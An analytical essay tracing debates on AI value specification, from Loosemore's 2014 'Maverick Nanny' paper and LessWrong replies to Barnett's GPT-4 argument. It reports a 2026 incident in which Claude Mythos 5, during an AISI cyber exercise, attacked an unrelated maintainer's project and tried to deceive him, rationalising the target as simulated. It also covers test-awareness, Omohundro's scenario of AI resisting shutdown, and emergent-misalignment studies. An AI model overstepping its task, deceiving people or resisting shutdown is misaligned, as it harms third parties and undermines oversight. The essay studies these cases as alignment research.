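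Developers have built something like Loosemore's check. A later commenter under Bensinger's essay pointed to constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles and is then trained on the results. The model's understanding of ethics thus helps shape its behavior without anyone defining ethics in code. This removes Bensinger's problem of timing but doesn't guarantee the result, because training can still leave a model with some Z that merely resembles the principles.

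Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was by then called, should take some encouragement from this. His example was GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. It usually did what people intended, even when their literal words could have meant something else, and it gave sensible answers about which outcomes were good or bad. He claimed that people could soon use such a model as a rough "human value function", a way of scoring outcomes about as well as an average person would, and that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

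He had evidence for that. In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A year later Soares showed an audience Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, and called it fairly realistic for fictional AI. MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that specifying people's full intentions in a form a machine could use was implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks, so an AI would have to learn them. But MIRI also wrote there that an AI able to work out the intended goals must still somehow be built to pursue them.

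Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it preferred, and the complexity of human wishes mattered because so much had to be put into the AI's preferences by an already unreliable process. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He had said so in his post, so Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett had expressly disowned. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting approval and shaping preferences is still sound, though, and GPT-4's behavior is weak evidence of what a far more powerful system would prefer.

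Bensinger conceded more, according to Barnett, who quotes him as saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. The surprise was considerable, since in 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

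Another critic of Barnett said that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning. That makes the model a much better adviser, but the AI could still ignore the advice, a problem Barnett had set aside.

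They also argued about what Bensinger's 2013 essay meant. People at MIRI cited its title to show that the problem had always been getting an AI to care. Barnett thought the essay was about an AI that cares too much, one that maximizes exactly the function its programmers wrote, whatever they intended. One reader replied that in that case the title was misleading, and that the argument did not apply to language models, which have no handwritten utility function.

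Barnett's reading fits the text better, since Bensinger repeatedly discussed programmers who don't know what to write. But the two readings describe the same failure for the machine Bensinger had in mind, which cares only about what is in its function. If the function leaves out the programmers' intentions, the machine doesn't care about them. The readings describe different failures only for a machine whose values come from training.

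A year later, Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly but had not changed his mind. In another exchange, a critic told him that GPT-4 was only "a tiny bit agentic", meaning it could hardly pursue a long task on its own, so its good behavior was little evidence of how the machines that worried people would behave. Barnett expected models to become much more agentic over the next few years while accepting correction about as readily as before.

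### What Claude Mythos 5 knew and did

By 2026, AI models were working on their own for long stretches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attacked an unrelated software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

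During the attack, the model described its targets as part of the exercise. To test whether it knew they were not, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before it acted. To the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

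After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

This is awkward for Loosemore, who had challenged his opponents to show that a machine could fail badly at one kind of judgment and still do well at the rest. Mythos 5 contradicted itself about whether the attack was acceptable but was still competent enough to plan and pursue one. Outwitting humanity would take far more competence, but the contradiction did not make the model harmless.

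The model isn't quite Bensinger's genie either. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. That is still worrying, but the explicit order changed its behavior far more than the facts about the victim had. A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't show that the model had the danger in mind while it worked. Across the models tested, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked.

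When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favored finishing the task, though their evidence for the cause was indirect. Mythos 5 seems to have adjusted its view of the facts to suit what it was already doing, whereas Bensinger had imagined an AI that sees the facts clearly and is unmoved by them.

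The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outside target in 60 percent of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, though GPT-6 Astra usually said the results it was getting were fabricated. The newer Claude models attempted an attack in 1 percent or fewer, and they mostly cited harm or the limits of the task when they stopped. When Mythos 5 stopped, it was mainly because of practical obstacles.

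That looks like the improvement Barnett would have hoped for, but the newer Claude models also flagged possible alignment tests much more readily. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

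## The 2014 paper and its critics

Loosemore (2014) developed his charge of incoherence into a full argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which he presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford in March 2014. He attacked a family of stories in which programmers try to make an AI friendly and it harms people anyway. He argued that such a machine would contain a logical contradiction, and that if anyone built one, it would notice the contradiction and make itself safe. A year later he posted a longer version on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and readers argued with him in hundreds of comments.

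### Three machines

Loosemore gave each of his targets a mocking name. The "Gobbling Psychopath" is his name for a scenario from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that an AI will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers take special precautions. Omohundro argued that nobody has to program this behavior, because it helps with almost any goal.

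The Maverick Nanny and its dopamine drip come from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Muehlhauser had described a similar machine, which finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them. Loosemore said that most of us would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser called the machine superintelligent.

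The Smiley Tiling Berserker comes from Yudkowsky's long-running argument with Bill Hibbard, who had suggested building superintelligent machines whose goal is human happiness. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and then use its output as the AI's goal. The AI behaves well while it is weak. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, because the network classifies them as smiles. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

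Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not prevent this. Many boundaries between "happy" and "not happy" fit the same pictures, and the simplest might count a molecular smiley as happy if the set contained no picture of one. If the programmers managed to exclude the smileys, the AI would make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

Hibbard's objection, though natural, confuses the AI as a whole with the network that scores its plans. The AI can tell the difference, but it acts on scores from a network that can't. This is Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. One LessWrong reader pointed out that Hibbard later gave up the proposal that had started the argument. Loosemore replied that he had quoted Hibbard only because the reaction was common, and that his own argument was different.

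### Asking the programmers first

Yudkowsky thought critics like Hibbard were picturing a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and overrules anything that looks like a mistake. Loosemore said no ghost was necessary because programmers could add checking code, a separate part of the AI that compares its motivation code with what the programmers say they intended.

Yudkowsky had called something like this "an extremely good idea", but he warned that it could also fail, because an AI designed to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might achieve more by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. In the 2015 version he accused Yudkowsky of secretly assuming that efficiency trumps everything else, when a designer could easily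 give it a low priority.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore had different checks in mind, and each was right about his own. Yudkowsky's check was a score. Suppose the AI rates each plan from 0 to 100 by how satisfied its programmers will end up. If honest corrections score 90 and rewiring the programmers' brains scores 100, the AI rewires them. It needs no special rule about efficiency to do this, because the score doesn't depend on asking permission. Loosemore's check was a veto, under which the AI may not carry out any plan until the programmers approve it. Rewiring them is itself a plan, so the AI has to propose it before it has changed their brains, and they refuse.

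A veto is still harder to write than Loosemore suggested. An AI can't ask permission for every half-degree turn of a robot arm, so it has to judge which plans are serious enough to mention. Loosemore told LessWrong readers that the AI would use background knowledge to decide, as people do. He also extended the veto from the programmers to everyone on Earth, and said a single objection would stop the AI from forcing a plan on people. One reader compared this to a homeowners' association in which somebody blocks everything out of spite.

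### The two designs

Loosemore believed that all three stories depended on one kind of machine, which he called Canonical Logical AI. He contrasted it with the kind he favored, swarm relaxation intelligence.

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm relaxation intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | Symbols that each stand for something in the world | Elements that may mean nothing individually |
| Inside each part | No active machinery, so combinations behave predictably | Active machinery, so combinations can behave in ways that are hard to predict |
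| Reasoning | Joins symbols into statements, gives each a degree of truth, and derives new ones by rules | All the elements adjust together to satisfy many weak constraints |
| Goals | Explicit goal statements, which it splits into subgoals, and a utility function that it maximizes | The same process of adjustment, with no single place that holds the goals |

These restrictions apply only to the core of a Canonical Logical AI, so it could still use a neural network for vision. Yudkowsky's smiley machine therefore counts as one, even though a neural network classifies the faces.

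A weak constraint is a clue that favors an answer without settling it. Suppose you read the letters WOR followed by a smudge that could be a K or an R. WORK is an English word and WORR isn't, and the rest of the sentence may be about somebody's job. Each clue makes a reading more or less likely until you settle on WORK, and any one clue could be wrong without changing the result. Loosemore admired an early model of word recognition that worked this way, and he wanted to build an entire mind, including its motives, on the same principle.

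Loosemore also counted how many intelligences of each kind already worked at a human level. He found no Canonical Logical AIs and about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, since he counted every person as one. The count was a good reason to distrust confident predictions about machines nobody had built. It was much weaker evidence that his own design was safe because, as another LessWrong reader observed, some people will kill others for inconveniencing them.

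### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore built his main argument on the machine's knowledge of its own limits. With one step that he added in 2015, it runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, new information can overturn what it believes, and it often has to cut a search short.
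2. The programmers tell the Maverick Nanny that the dopamine drip is the result of just such an error. For the story to work, the Nanny has to go ahead anyway, as though its conclusions were beyond error. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
3. The Nanny therefore knows that it is fallible and is also built to act as if it were infallible, which is a contradiction.
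4. A machine that ignored a contradiction this large would have ignored others throughout its development, and would never have become superintelligent.
5. A machine intelligent enough to notice the contradiction would remove it. It would turn itself into a swarm relaxation intelligence and put the checking code in the most secure place it could.

Loosemore expected defenders of the stories to accuse him of anthropomorphism, either for assuming that a machine must think like a person or for assuming that it would share human values. He denied both, saying that he held the machine only to ordinary standards of logical consistency and that his argument didn't mention human morals. He also dismissed a formal definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which he thought let people call an incoherent machine intelligent.

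This is a fair defense if the contradiction is real. Because Loosemore gave up any appeal to the AI's sympathy or good sense, his argument depends entirely on that contradiction.

Loosemore became slightly more cautious in 2015. In the first abstract, the AI modified itself "to make itself safe", while in the second it became less unstable and "(probably) safer". The AI would now help its developers with the redesign and recommend the new design to them, long before anyone gave it access to dopamine. But he still concluded that even the worst-designed Canonical Logical AI would never become one of the three monsters.

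### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

In Bensinger's version of the story, the Nanny's utility function counts only dopamine. Because the Nanny knows it can make mistakes, it has good reason to check whether the pumps will fail, whether brains adapt to the drug, and whether it has miscounted the population. If the programmers have evidence on any of these questions, it should listen. But when they say that dopamine was never what they wanted, they tell it nothing about how much dopamine the drip will produce. Doubting itself makes the Nanny maximize dopamine more carefully, but it can believe the programmers completely and carry on without contradicting itself.

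The argument therefore fails at step 2 for this machine. The Nanny acts on its goal without believing that the goal is correct or that its reasoning is infallible. A LessWrong commenter called Furcas made this objection and added that Yudkowsky considered the Doctrine as crazy as Loosemore did.

Loosemore replied that Omohundro had accepted "without hesitation" at the symposium that the Doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were discussing. He also said he had invented the term to summarize what such an AI does. In his view, an AI that sticks to the literal meaning of its goal, despite massive evidence that this isn't what the goal was for, follows the Doctrine by definition.

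That reply saves step 2 but undermines step 3. If the Doctrine is only a name for the behavior, then Yudkowsky's AI does follow it, but an AI can behave that way and know that it makes mistakes without contradiction. If the Doctrine is a belief in one's own infallibility, the contradiction is real, but Yudkowsky's AI doesn't hold that belief. Another reader asked about these two meanings. Loosemore saw no substantial difference between them, and blamed the scenarios' inventors for not being clearer.

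Loosemore's own revisions suggest a difference between his Nanny and Bensinger's genie. In the 2014 paper, the Nanny only had to tell its programmers "I don't care." In 2015, Loosemore had it add that its conclusions were correct because of the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Bensinger's genie would also say that it doesn't care, but it wouldn't need to add the claim about the Doctrine.

Loosemore's best evidence that others assumed the Doctrine was a chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm about a "Golem Genie", an enormously powerful machine that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. He called this a clear statement of the Doctrine. But a machine can follow a specification exactly and still doubt all its beliefs about how to do so.

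Loosemore's argument is much stronger for an AI that has to work out what its goal means. He imagined a gardening robot that is told to pick strawberries and concludes that it should use a flamethrower. The robot knows what people do with strawberries, can predict that these will reach the kitchen as charcoal, and can hear the cooks shouting. If its goal is to bring the cooks what they want, all this is evidence that it has made a mistake, and ignoring it would be stupid. A reader called Vaniver agreed, but pointed out that someone has to build the robot to care what the cooks want, and that a robot built simply to complete tasks would not have this reason to stop.

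The last step has a similar problem. An AI might well redesign itself to reason better, but it would judge the new design by its existing goal. A commenter who discussed the paper with Loosemore at length said the result could be a weak-constraint system that still rearranges the universe to suit the original goal.

### The objections on LessWrong

Several readers thought Loosemore was taking illustrations too literally. One said that the drip and the smiley faces were examples, and that programmers could guard against any particular disaster but couldn't list every disaster in advance. Loosemore had complained that it was unfair to assume the programmers would leave out an obvious fix, since the stories were supposed to be about programmers who had done their best. He later added that he was attacking the whole class of such stories, because in each one the AI failed to use the enormous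 amount of context it had. He challenged his critics to find a disaster that could get past an AI that did use it.

One critic suggested an AI that considers everything people care about and still decides to sterilize them, because some considerations outweigh others. Loosemore replied that for this to happen, thousands of constraints would have to fail independently and at the same time.

It matters a great deal whether the errors are independent. Suppose an AI has 1,000 constraints, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and it causes a disaster only if at least half of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of disaster is less than one in a trillion trillion. If all the constraints come from the same flawed training, and there is a 10 percent chance that it makes them all wrong, the chance of disaster is one in ten. The commenter who had criticized the redesign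 told Loosemore that the errors were unlikely to be independent. Loosemore said that the constraints in such systems were extremely independent, but he offered no proof, and he agreed that his design could never come with a mathematical guarantee of good behavior.

Others asked what in the AI's code would compare its goal with its knowledge. An AI that finds a function labelled "programmersSatisfied" might conclude that its programmers had told it exactly what would satisfy them. Loosemore replied that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, and that a plan is easy to recognize as wrong when it clashes with everything the AI knows about happiness and people are screaming at it to stop. But developers have to write those checks. If safety depends on a good one, a badly designed AI could lack it and be unsafe, contrary to Loosemore's claim that even the worst design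 would be safe.

A good check also needs the right concepts. The AI's concept of forcing people might match ours in every test but still fail to cover clever manipulation. Loosemore believed that minds built from many weak constraints would arrive at much the same concepts, and that "manipulation" would naturally end up close to "deception" and "harm". He was working on a proof but admitted he didn't have one yet.

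One reader agreed that fixed goals were risky, but warned that an AI able to revise its goals might, after many revisions, destroy everything its first version cared about. Loosemore answered that rigidity wasn't the issue, and that an AI which found its goals in conflict with its knowledge could go into a safe mode and wait for help. A safe mode handles sudden conflicts better than slow drift, since each small revision might look reasonable to the version that makes it. In 2005 Loosemore had been happy for an AI to choose its own motives. By 2015 he expected it to return itself to the course its designers had set. This is safer, but it assumes that the AI keeps an accurate record of that course.

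Another reader suspected a "no true Scotsman" argument, in which someone defends a claim about Scotsmen by refusing to count any Scotsman who contradicts it. Loosemore might be refusing to call any AI that caused a catastrophe truly superintelligent. Loosemore replied that if someone says a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, you can fairly object that no sea slug could do that, because sea slugs are tiny and have soft mouths. He thought the Nanny's incoherence was the same kind of obstacle. The reader found this reassuring. It is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it depends on Loosemore having found something that rules out the Nanny the way a soft mouth rules out the bite, and the contradiction in step 3 doesn't rule it out.

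Loosemore's score on the site fell by 13 points within a couple of days. He said that practicing AI builders found his points obvious, and that those at the symposium would never consider using a utility function and a stack of goals in a real system. If he was right, this is a good argument that nobody would build the Nanny, but it doesn't show that the Nanny couldn't exist.

### Neural networks

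Loosemore was largely right about the choice of design. In 2015 he wrote that Canonical Logical AI "just does not work" and was the reason AI had not yet been achieved. The most capable systems today are neural networks, which store information across billions of numbers that nobody labelled by hand. They are good at using context, and nobody writes their values as a list of goal statements.

They are not quite what he proposed, though. He praised what the researcher Yann LeCun had called the "unreasonable effectiveness" of neural networks, but he thought most people in the field were stuck in a dead end because their networks were too simple. He wanted elements that could be created and destroyed as the system ran. He also called reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, "just a disaster", and laughed at the suggestion that a program which had learned Atari games this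 way was the most general AI so far. Developers have since made fairly simple networks enormously larger and now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them.

Loosemore's view that values should depend on a great deal of context has gained support. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, much as Loosemore wanted the checking code's decision to be final.

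Research on "emergent misalignment" is harder for him to accommodate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

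Follow-up work found the same effect with other kinds of bad training. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". They could make the model behave worse or better by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

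Loosemore had said that a single faulty constraint could never unbalance a system with many constraints. Thousands of bad examples are more than one faulty constraint, and most of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. But although the examples concerned only code, they changed what the model said about people and power. Its values were spread across the network and still changed together, which is what the commenter who doubted that errors would be independent had feared.

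Part of the experiment favors Loosemore. When Betley's team kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the misalignment almost disappeared. The model had learned something from the apparent intention behind the code, which is the kind of sensitivity to context Loosemore expected from a network. The OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior, so a repair can spread through the same connections as a narrow fault, provided somebody notices the fault.
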